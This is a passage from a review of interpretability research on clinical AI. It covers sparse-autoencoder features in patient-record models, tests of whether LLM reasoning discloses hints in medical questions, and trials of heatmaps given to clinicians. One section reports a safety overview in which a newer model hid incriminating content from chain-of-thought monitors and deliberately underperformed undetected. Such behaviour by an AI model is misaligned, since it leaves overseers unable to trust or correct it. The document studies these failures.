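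The individual examples are more persuasive. Feature 2187, from layer 6 on MIMIC-IV, is most active on very high troponin, but also responds to high white blood cell counts and drugs that replace lost salts. It was the strongest single predictor of death among all 3,072 features. Feature 696 responds to three kinds of drug that doctors combine to sedate patients on ventilators. Feature 60 is active almost entirely on the blood thinner warfarin.

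However, the team picked its examples from features that looked tidy. Very high troponin accounts for only 30% of feature 2187's activity, so a label such as "high troponin with raised white cells" may leave out much of what the feature does. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) class a label supported only by selected examples as weak evidence. A better test would use the label to predict when the feature will be active in new patients, including near misses such as those with high troponin but a normal white cell count.

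### One feature in five comes back

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce a different dictionary of features. Sainsbury and colleagues trained theirs on INSPECT with three random seeds and looked for features that pointed in nearly the same direction in all three runs. The share was 21% at layer 6 and 42% at layer 0, where most features stand for a few tokens. The team cites a figure of 30% for large language models.

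A hospital that retrained the autoencoder on the same records and the same prediction model would lose about four in five of its layer-6 features. The study doesn't report whether feature 2187 would remain, and the team advises readers to treat individual features as illustrations.

The other features may still be real. One run may produce a single feature for infection while another produces separate features for lung infections and blood infections. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe this splitting, and a related problem in which a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one. The broad "infection" feature might then stay inactive for a patient with pneumonia even though the network represents the infection, and a doctor who saw this could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

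### Predicting death from the features

The team also checked how much useful information the features keep. They averaged each patient's features over a period and used them in a logistic regression to predict death. They did the same with the original hidden values and with counts of each token. The third data set, eICU, covers 208 hospitals, and FlatASCEND was not trained on it.

| Records used | Features | Original hidden values | Token counts |
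|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT, one year (three-year outcome) | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

On MIMIC-IV, the features predicted death with lower AUCs than the hidden values they came from, and lower than counts of how often each token occurred. This is a serious problem for the method because the counts are already readable. Someone who wanted an understandable model of these patients would have done better to use the counts and skip both networks. The INSPECT result was in the same direction but is based on only 41 deaths. On eICU, the features beat the counts and predicted almost as well as the hidden values.

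Rebuilding 384 values from 16 features loses about 10% of the variation at layer 6 on MIMIC-IV, and some of that lost variation probably matters for predicting survival. The comparison used very simple prediction formulas, so a more flexible one might narrow the gap.

With records from the whole hospital stay, the features looked far better, with an AUC on MIMIC-IV of 0.997, against 0.975 for the hidden values. But the last entries before a death may include orders for comfort care or the withdrawal of treatment, which make the outcome nearly obvious. Sainsbury and colleagues publish these results for transparency and base their conclusions on the earlier periods. The first Epic sepsis model had a similar problem, since much of its apparent accuracy came from scores calculated after doctors had begun to act.

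### Switching features off

A feature can predict death even if the network doesn't use it. Researchers can test whether the network uses a feature by changing the feature's value and checking whether the output changes.

Sainsbury and colleagues tried this with warfarin, which raises a blood measurement called INR by slowing clotting. In the futures that FlatASCEND simulates, patients on warfarin also tend to get higher INR results. The team turned down or switched off the features that respond to high INR and repeated the simulations for 200 patients. Replacing the hidden values with their reconstruction would have added the autoencoder's own errors, so in three of the four experiments they added only the intended change:

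```
h_new = h + W_dec (z_new - z)
```

If FlatASCEND relied on these features, the effect of warfarin should have weakened. In the experiment with the largest change, it fell by 0.140, compared with an average of 0.055 when the team altered the same number of random features. But altering one of the random sets changed it by about as much. In another experiment, removing the INR features made the warfarin effect slightly stronger. None of the four results was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the network uses these features to link warfarin to INR.

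Even a clear result would have left some doubt. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which editing a language model's hidden values changed its answer through a pathway that had been inactive before the edit. The change therefore did not show how the model normally reached its answer.

### Other clinical models in 2026

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, tied each of their 1,280 features, or concepts, to up to four time windows and a short list of measurements. A concept can therefore describe something like falling blood pressure during the second night. Another network selects the concepts behind each prediction. To test these selections, the team replaced each of the highest-ranked measurements with the patient's nearest other reading of the same kind. For four of the five prediction models, this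 changed the predictions more than replacing the measurements that other explanation methods ranked highest. When the team retrained everything, the concepts were fairly similar, with a 77% overlap in their measurements. That figure isn't comparable with FlatASCEND's 21%, which measures something else.

Four clinicians rated 30 of the concept labels, which a language model had written, and gave them average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. The concepts were coherent partly because training pushed each one towards measurements from one organ system. Without this organisation and the time windows, coherence fell from 92% to 37%, while faithfulness hardly changed. A language model acting as judge usually preferred the reasoning in explanations based on concepts to that in explanations based on single measurements, but the advantage was no longer clear once the team removed the labels,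 so readers may like an explanation mainly for its vocabulary.

Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, offer a more objective check because software can measure features of the trace directly. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan (2026) trained 450 sparse autoencoders on six ECG models. For each of 49 measurements, such as heart rate, the benchmark selects the feature that best tracks it in the training data, then tests that feature on new patients. The average correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.35, depending on the model. At 0.35, a feature accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a measurement. Correlations for features from random dictionaries were 0.03 to 0.09 lower, so training helped modestly.

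The model whose hidden values were easiest to reconstruct ranked fifth of six on this test, and a different model had the most repeatable features. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary is useful to a cardiologist. *CADENCE* (2026) describes a dictionary of about 8,000 "cardiac atoms" from one ECG model and reports that they match clinical concepts far better than single hidden units do. Single units would be easy to improve on, though, if they mix concepts as much as the superposition hypothesis suggests.

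Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used features to change a model rather than to explain it. Their models read discharge notes and predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. These models can learn shortcuts from templates, separators and other traces of how a hospital writes its notes. Mu and Chen had a language model label every feature three times. They subtracted a feature from the hidden values if all three labels described a formatting or anonymisation artefact unrelated to mortality, then trained the later layers without that feature.

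Subtracting features raised the AUC from 0.832 to 0.858 for one network. Deleting the artefacts from the text, which requires no sparse autoencoder during training, gave 0.855. The gap between the two methods was larger in some other settings, and in a few of them subtracting features slightly lowered the AUC. All the notes came from one institution, so the study could not test whether removing local habits helps a model work elsewhere, which is the main reason for removing them.

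The method also lists the concepts that moved each prediction. Palliative care and metastatic cancer raised the predicted risk, while walking independently lowered it. These effects make sense, but a mention of palliative care in a note largely reflects what the patient's doctors already expected. A readable feature can therefore reflect doctors' judgement, as a count of test orders can.

### The record in language models

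Researchers developed the current form of the method on large language models. Its best-known result is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic turned up until a chatbot worked the bridge into every response. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review others' comparisons of the method with simpler ones. On 113 text classification tasks, classifiers built on sparse features did no better than those built on the original hidden values. Ordinary prompting also worked better than turning up a feature when the goal was to make a model discuss a chosen subject. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

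Peng and colleagues argue that these tests all start with a known concept, and that the method is more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. A researcher can train a detector for mentions of dogs, but has no such target when trying to learn what makes people click on a headline. A dictionary of features supplies a list of candidates. The argument is reasonable, and the FlatASCEND results fit its first half, since predicting death has a known target. But the list is useful only if enough of the candidates hold up when tested.

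Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, ran a large medical test of this. They extracted 4,285 features from models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, and checked each for associations with 141 diseases that patients developed one to four years later. Of 604,185 possible pairs, 4,463 passed a strict statistical threshold, and these involved 397 features. When the team applied the same features to other patients, about 69% of the associations held up at the original site and 74% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 55% of the associations from scans and reports held up.

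Many of the associations were already known. For example, a feature for cirrhosis predicted liver cancer in all four groups of patients. The more interesting candidates are among the high-risk features from scans, nearly half of which radiologists had not consistently mentioned in their reports. Some features also picked up tubes, drains and the after-effects of surgery, so an association may reflect earlier treatment. The team used the same trained dictionary throughout, so the results show that its associations recur but not whether retraining would produce the same features.

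Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that, in several settings, sparse autoencoders got similar interpretability scores on trained language models and on models with random parameters. Some heatmap methods failed similar comparisons between trained and randomized models. The survey therefore calls for separate evidence that a feature is readable, that it is useful for a task and that the model uses it in its own calculation.

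### A doctor looking at feature 2187

Suppose a hospital displayed feature 2187 next to a patient's risk score, with the label "high troponin with raised white cells". The doctor could check both results in the patient's record. If neither was abnormal, she would know the label didn't fit this patient. If both were abnormal, she would have learned little, because either result would probably have worried her already.

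She could not conclude that the score was high because of this feature, since nobody has shown that FlatASCEND uses it that way. She also could not work out how much the risk would fall if the troponin level fell, or count on seeing the same feature after the next update. Duan and Mu and Chen both present their work as research that is not ready to guide patient care.

Developers can use a sparse autoencoder's features today to identify possible artefacts a model may have learned, then delete those artefacts from the input and run the model again. With Deep Patient, the method might show whether high schizophrenia scores were associated with signs of earlier psychiatric care. A medical researcher could treat feature 2187 as a hypothesis that high troponin is more dangerous when the white cell count is also raised, and test it using only the two blood results and the patients' outcomes.

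## Language models that write out reasons for a diagnosis

Deep Patient returned a score with no reasons. A large language model such as the one behind ChatGPT can read the same patient's history and return a diagnosis with several paragraphs of fluent reasons. But it generates those reasons one word fragment at a time, like all its text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe how it arrived at the diagnosis.

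Many recent models write a long series of working notes, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they write the response meant for the user. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, point out that leading AI companies withhold the full trace, so a doctor who uses their models usually sees only the response.

### A test with one added sentence

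The standard test of a model's written reasons is to change something in the question and check whether the reasons mention the change. In an invented example, a 45-year-old woman has sudden breathlessness, a fast pulse and tingling fingers two days after a long flight. Asked to choose between a blood clot in the lung and a panic attack, a model picks the clot in most of 50 runs. The researchers then add one sentence: "The referring doctor believes this is a panic attack." The model now mostly answers "panic attack" and gives the fast pulse and tingling fingers as its reasons, without mentioning the doctor's opinion.

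Both findings are in the record and fit a panic attack, but they were also there when the model answered "clot". The added sentence changed the answer but does not appear in the reasons. Researchers can also change details about the patient, for example from a woman to a man, and check whether the answer changes without any mention of sex in the reasons.

The usual result is a disclosure rate:

```
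disclosure rate = influenced answers whose text mentions the hint
                  -----------------------------------------------
                  all answers that the hint influenced
```

A low rate shows that the reasons are incomplete, but not that everything in them is false. The hint might have failed if the woman's fingers had not been tingling.

### From Turpin to the reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biases to the prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted with these biases, but their explanations never mentioned them.

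In an example inspired by that work, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025, *Walk the Talk?*) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex.

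*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, applied the test to two reasoning models with six types of hint: an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had already given this answer, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, a clue to what the automatic grader expected, and an answer obtained without authorisation. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced it.

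Young repeated the test on 12 models with published parameters and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on that definition. For the expert-opinion hints, one automatic judge counted 53.9% of the influenced answers as disclosing the hint, while another procedure counted 97.3% of the same answers.

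### Wrong hints in medical exam questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. The team then added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". ChatGPT chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint in 51% of cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

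These models learn to follow their users' instructions, so it isn't surprising that such a blunt hint works. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared it with a subtler hint on 8,627 medical questions. One version of each question ended with a made-up clinical claim supporting a wrong option, and another ended with a bare assertion that the same option was correct. For the disclosure figures, they used a subset of 1,153 questions and counted every response, including those in which the model did not follow the hint.

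| Model | Wrong option chosen after false evidence | Wrong option chosen after bare assertion | Response mentions false evidence | Response mentions assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the false evidence did, and the responses mentioned it less. It raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, but by only 4 when it was attributed to the patient.

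A response that doesn't mention a hint may or may not have adopted the wrong answer. Among responses that left out the assertion, 61% to 88% had adopted it, depending on the model, compared with only 2% to 15% of those that left out the false evidence. A doctor doesn't know which kind of error, if any, is in the patient's file, so she can't tell from the omission whether the model was misled.

The reasoning traces mentioned the hint much more often, in 81% to 98% of cases for the two models whose traces the researchers could read. Young found a similar gap using a rough keyword search. About 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers.

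Linzmayer and Elhadad also had a smaller model look for misled answers, with a cut-off that allowed 5% false alarms. When it read gpt-oss-120b's traces, it caught 46% of the misled answers, and 78% once the researchers had described the typical signs. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers had worked out those signs from the same data. When it read only the responses, it never caught more than 32%. Even so, a hospital that can see only the responses lacks the text that is more useful for spotting misled answers.

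### Removing and changing clinical findings

A hint is an artificial addition to a patient's file. Matton and colleagues instead removed findings that were already in the question, and compared how much each one mattered with how often the explanations cited it. They used 30 exam questions about hypothetical patients and ran each version 50 times. In simplified form, the calculation for a finding c is:

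```
effect(c)    = sum over answers y of  P'(y) * log( P'(y) / P(y) )
mention(c)   = share of explanations that cite c as a reason
faithfulness = correlation between effect and mention
               over the findings in a question
```

P(y) is the share of runs that give answer y to the original question, and P'(y) is the share after the researchers remove c. If removing a finding lowers one answer from 90% to 60% of runs and raises another from 10% to 40%, the finding's effect is about 0.31.

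GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match. These estimates are rough because there were so few questions, and the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 0.18 to 0.77. One question was about a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused hospital meals. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other finding (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her blood pressure and pulse, which had an effect of only 0.07.

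In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed details in medical questions, such as a patient's age or the severity of a condition. In one question about preventing acute mountain sickness, they replaced "acute" with "chronic". The model Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the team could read, the written reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

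That figure overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them. So in most cases the model was right to keep its answer, and an explanation can reasonably leave out a detail that makes no difference. The mountain sickness example is more damaging because the model's explanation described a different question from the one it was given.

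Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, changed the model's internal representation of the patient's race instead of the text. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a feature in each of two small Gemma-2 models that responded to mentions of Black patients. They strengthened this feature while the models read 500 hospital summaries and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively.

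None of the written reasons mentioned race. In one case the model cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. But the features also responded to words such as "incarceration" and "cocaine", so turning them up may have added more than race. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) proposes a cleaner test, which changes only the patient's pronouns and compares both the answers and the reasoning.

### Can reasoning be faithful and leave out the hint?

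Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's written reasoning omits a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. The text might correctly describe the steps that led to the answer but omit what started them.

Linzmayer and Elhadad tested whether the written reasoning affects the answer. They chose 40 traces from the smaller DeepSeek model in which a hint had led the model to the wrong answer but the text never mentioned the hint. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the beginning to the same question without the hint, and had the model answer 30 times. With the hint removed, any bias towards the wrong answer had to come from the text.

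The wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the hint was false evidence, and about 70% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The later rise may only reflect models' tendency to settle on an answer near the end, which the researchers couldn't rule out because they had no traces from unhinted questions to compare. But in these cases the reasoning was more than a justification added to a finished answer. It carried the hint's influence without mentioning the hint, and a doctor would need to know about the hint to discount it.

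Other experiments suggest that the written reasoning often contributes little to the answer. When Xu and colleagues damaged the reasoning and had the models continue from it, accuracy hardly changed. Afolabi and colleagues took the passages of a question that the model had quoted to support its answer and blacked them out one at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Like other deletion tests, though, this one can miss findings that matter, because several findings in an exam question often point to the same diagnosis.

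### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The case for trusting the written reasoning is stronger when the problem is hard. A standard transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each word fragment, so it may need to write down intermediate results and read them back to solve a problem with many dependent steps. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite work from 2025 in which monitors performed well when the task forced the model to work through the misbehaviour in its written reasoning.

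Most medical exam questions probably don't have this property. Xu and colleagues found that their models were just as accurate without written reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues describe a study in which Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". Every model's accuracy fell substantially, which would be expected if the models had partly been recognising familiar answers. Working out a drug dose from a patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines might be more likely to have the property, but none of these studies tested such a task.

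The advantage may also shrink as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that misbehaviour was harder to detect by reading the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could better control what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it deliberately underperformed without the monitors noticing.

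OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also says that it saw no sign of reasoning hidden in a secret code and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than Sol. The overview shows that a newer model can be both more capable and harder to check by reading its reasoning, but it reports no medical tests, so it doesn't show that Astra's reasons for a diagnosis are less faithful.

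According to Fortune (2026), Astra's design, a "looped" transformer, also alarmed several safety experts. It passes its hidden values through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more calculation before it writes anything. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

### Reasons a doctor can check

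A written reason can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its diagnosis. Suppose the response about the invented patient had listed her recent flight, breathlessness and fast pulse as reasons to suspect a clot. A doctor could confirm all three in the record, look up the risk after long flights and order a scan. The doctor would then have a justification for the diagnosis that she could judge by the evidence, without knowing what happened in the network. An explanation of the model would have to identify what caused its answer.

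Checking a model's written explanation requires expertise but not access to the model. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians reviewed the explanations that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for their own readings of electrocardiograms. They judged 57.5% of GPT-4o's explanations and 54.1% of Gemini's completely incorrect. The clinicians agreed with each other on about nine explanations in ten, so a specialist could recognise these errors.

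Patients are less able to do this. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally well.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether written reasons help doctors reach the right diagnosis. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

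Some of that benefit may have come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it did not. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but the advantage was not significant when the team compared only cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their results for wrong advice offer little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning steps gave the model's diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who saw the standard output.

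## A trial of whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong model

GPT-4 was right in most of the cases that Spitzer and colleagues gave their radiologists. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, focused on wrong advice instead. They gave clinicians predictions from deliberately faulty models, along with heatmaps that revealed the fault, and measured whether the heatmaps reduced the effect of the wrong advice. Regulators had called for explanations partly so that clinicians could catch such errors, but nobody had established that explanations help them do so.

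### Nine patients with respiratory failure

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part in a web survey of nine vignettes, or short case descriptions. Each vignette included a patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. For each patient, the clinicians separately assessed how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. A clinician's accuracy was the share of these three assessments per patient that were correct across the vignettes.

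According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, clinicians first saw two vignettes without AI, to measure baseline accuracy, then six with a model's rating of each disease, and a last one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI vignettes used a sound model and three a biased one, so every clinician saw both. The trial randomized only whether clinicians also saw heatmaps; 226 did and 231 did not.

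One biased model rated patients aged 80 or older as highly likely to have pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team had trained a network to predict age from X-rays and presented it to the clinicians as a pneumonia predictor. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the model's heatmap highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density can reveal age.

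### The results

Baseline accuracy was 73.0% (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how far accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Heatmap | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to about 62%, or 64% with heatmaps. Jabbour and colleagues estimated the benefit of the heatmaps at 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so it could easily be due to chance. Heatmaps might still help against a biased model, since at the top of that interval they would have restored almost two-thirds of the lost accuracy. But the trial makes it very unlikely that they would restore all of it.

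Without heatmaps, the biased models did harm mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients didn't have. This lowered specificity, the share of people without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it.

The 1.5-point advantage of heatmaps with the sound model is also too small for these intervals to establish.

The losses from the biased model were much larger than the gains from the sound one. Suppose that a share q of the predictions a clinician sees are as faulty as the biased ones in the trial. Without heatmaps, gains and losses balance when

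```
(1 - q) * 2.9 = q * 11.3
q = 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20
```

If more than one prediction in five were this bad, clinicians would do better without the AI. With heatmaps, the same calculation gives a threshold of one in three. That improvement would be useful if it were real, but it depends on two small differences in the trial that could be due to chance.

### What a web survey leaves out

A clinician answering a survey can't examine the patient, order another scan or wait an hour to see whether a drug works, and a wrong answer harms no one. On real wards, interruptions and time pressure could make clinicians rely on a model more, while responsibility for a patient could make them check it more carefully. We therefore can't tell from the trial how many patients a biased model would harm, or whether the loss in practice would be closer to 5 points or 20.

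The clinicians also had only six AI predictions to learn from, half of them biased. Staff who used a pneumonia model for several months might notice that it flags nearly everyone over 80. The participants were fairly young clinicians who make treatment decisions, with a median age of 34. Other clinicians might understand the heatmaps better.

Simulations can test treatment decisions in something like their normal setting, although each session takes far more work than a survey. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, intensive-care physicians assessed six simulated sepsis patients by reviewing their data and examining a mannequin. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse then asked them to prescribe fluids and blood-pressure drugs for the next hour.

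### Why an obvious fault went unnoticed

The heatmaps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these faults obvious and expected participants to notice them. The clinicians still made the errors, even though the heatmaps showed what was wrong with the model. So the problem with the randomised networks, where some heatmaps hardly depended on the model, can't explain the trial's disappointing result.

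To use such a map, a clinician has to look at it, know what the colours mean, recognise that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that the prediction is worthless, and then diagnose the patient as if they had never seen it. Failing at any one of these steps is enough for the wrong prediction to affect the diagnosis. In Jabbour's words, "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself".

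According to *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), the most common error in studies of people working with AI is over-reliance, the habit of accepting a model's output without checking it properly. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) notes that experts also over-rely on AI and that training does not reliably remove the tendency.

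An explanation may encourage over-reliance, because people take it as a sign that the model is competent. The same paper cites a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, correct or not. Jabbour's trial shows no clear sign of this effect, since the group with heatmaps did slightly better with the biased model than the group without them.

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers can keep the model's advice and replace the explanation with nonsense. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test. The researchers shuffled the facts and the contributions assigned to them, and experts checked that none of the results matched a plausible but rare case. Clinicians then received the model's insulin dose without knowing that the explanation was faulty. If they follow the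 advice as readily as before, the content of the explanation can't be persuading them. The test was exploratory and covered only ten cases.

Clinicians may also misunderstand what a heatmap is for. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, most doctors preferred one type of explanation over another, and some said this was because it marked the polyp more accurately. But the maps were supposed to show why the model made its prediction, and a model can detect a polyp for bad reasons. A doctor who expects the map to point at the disease may see highlighted bones as a badly drawn map rather than as evidence that the model is broken.

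### The "false hope" argument

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable AI in health care* (2021) that explanations would not do what regulators and doctors wanted. They wrote that current methods can't give anyone good grounds to trust or reject a single prediction. A heatmap over the lung shows where the model responded but not what it responded to. The doctor has to supply the meaning herself, and will tend to assume that the model responded to what she would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues therefore recommended thorough validation as the better safeguard for patients. They still thought explanations were useful for developers and auditors who study a model's general behaviour.

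Jabbour's heatmaps had no measurable protective effect even though, unlike the maps their argument concerns, they did not look sensible, at least to the people who designed the trial. In this respect, the trial gives more reason to doubt heatmaps than the argument did.

The best reply is that validation can also miss problems. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from a very large number of recorded facts. A closer look showed that a priest's visit strongly predicted death. Using the visits would improve the model's results in any test on the same hospital's records, but its predictions could go wrong if the pattern of visits changed. An explanation exposes the dependence before that happens. The article argues that clinicians should be central to evaluating models throughout their use, much as they help to monitor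 the safety of drugs.

Ghassemi and her colleagues could accept all of this, because people studying the models, rather than doctors deciding about one patient, found both the priest and the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. Rudin would go further and replace the opaque model with an interpretable one, so that a review like the one in Münster could remove the bad parts before any patient got a score.

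Whether clinicians should also get explanations of individual predictions remains in dispute. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* calls it perfectly understandable that health workers ask for some transparency about a particular output, since it could help them decide how far to trust it. Several experiments since 2023 provide evidence on whether explanations help clinicians do this.

### Bleeding on brain scans

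Jabbour's trial tested whether explanations keep clinicians from following wrong advice. Clinicians can also mistakenly reject correct advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) examined both mistakes, and the trial later appeared in The Lancet Digital Health. Yesil (2026) summarises the published results in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*.

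The 125 participants were 50 radiologists and 75 other physicians and medical trainees. Each looked for bleeding inside the skull on the same 50 head scans in three separate sessions. They read every scan once without AI, once with only the AI's prediction and once with the prediction plus annotations on the image. The AI's advice was correct for 80% of the scans.

Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a reader who would have been right 80% of the time alone, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. The comparison includes the benefit of the prediction itself and leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong, so it can't show that the improvement came from the visual annotations, although news of the trial presented it that way. Gaube and colleagues found better evidence for the annotations,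 which reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding.

Ignoring correct advice did more harm in this trial than following wrong advice. This may be partly because 40 predictions were correct and 10 were wrong, which gave readers four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. If half the predictions had been faulty, as in Jabbour's AI vignettes, the result might have been different.

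Still, there is a good reason why annotations could help here when heatmaps did not in Jabbour's trial. An annotation marks a place on the scan where the reader can check for blood herself, so it doesn't matter much whether the annotation faithfully describes how the network reached its answer. A heatmap on the collarbones shows her only that the model is unreliable, and she still has to make the whole diagnosis.

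Checking takes time, though. Correct annotated advice shortened reading by 1.8 seconds per scan, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Skin lesions and persuasive text

In another trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. Some saw only an AI prediction, while others also saw an explanation, such as a text written by a language model (Digital Health Insights, 2026). HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the physicians resisted wrong advice better than the laypeople did, and performed best with the prediction alone.

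Timing also mattered, as people relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own opinion. The AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when a picture contained unusual features or unrelated artefacts. Someone who adopts the AI's view before looking properly may therefore make mistakes in cases she would have judged better on her own.

The study suggests making users commit to an initial diagnosis before they see any AI output, as an inexpensive remedy. This would suit a radiologist reading scans, who can form an opinion first, but not a sepsis alert, which is meant to draw attention to a patient nobody was worried about.

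### Accuracy, trust and satisfaction

Much of the research on explanations doesn't measure whether people make better decisions. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Some of the eight measured accuracy, while others measured only what people thought of the explanations.

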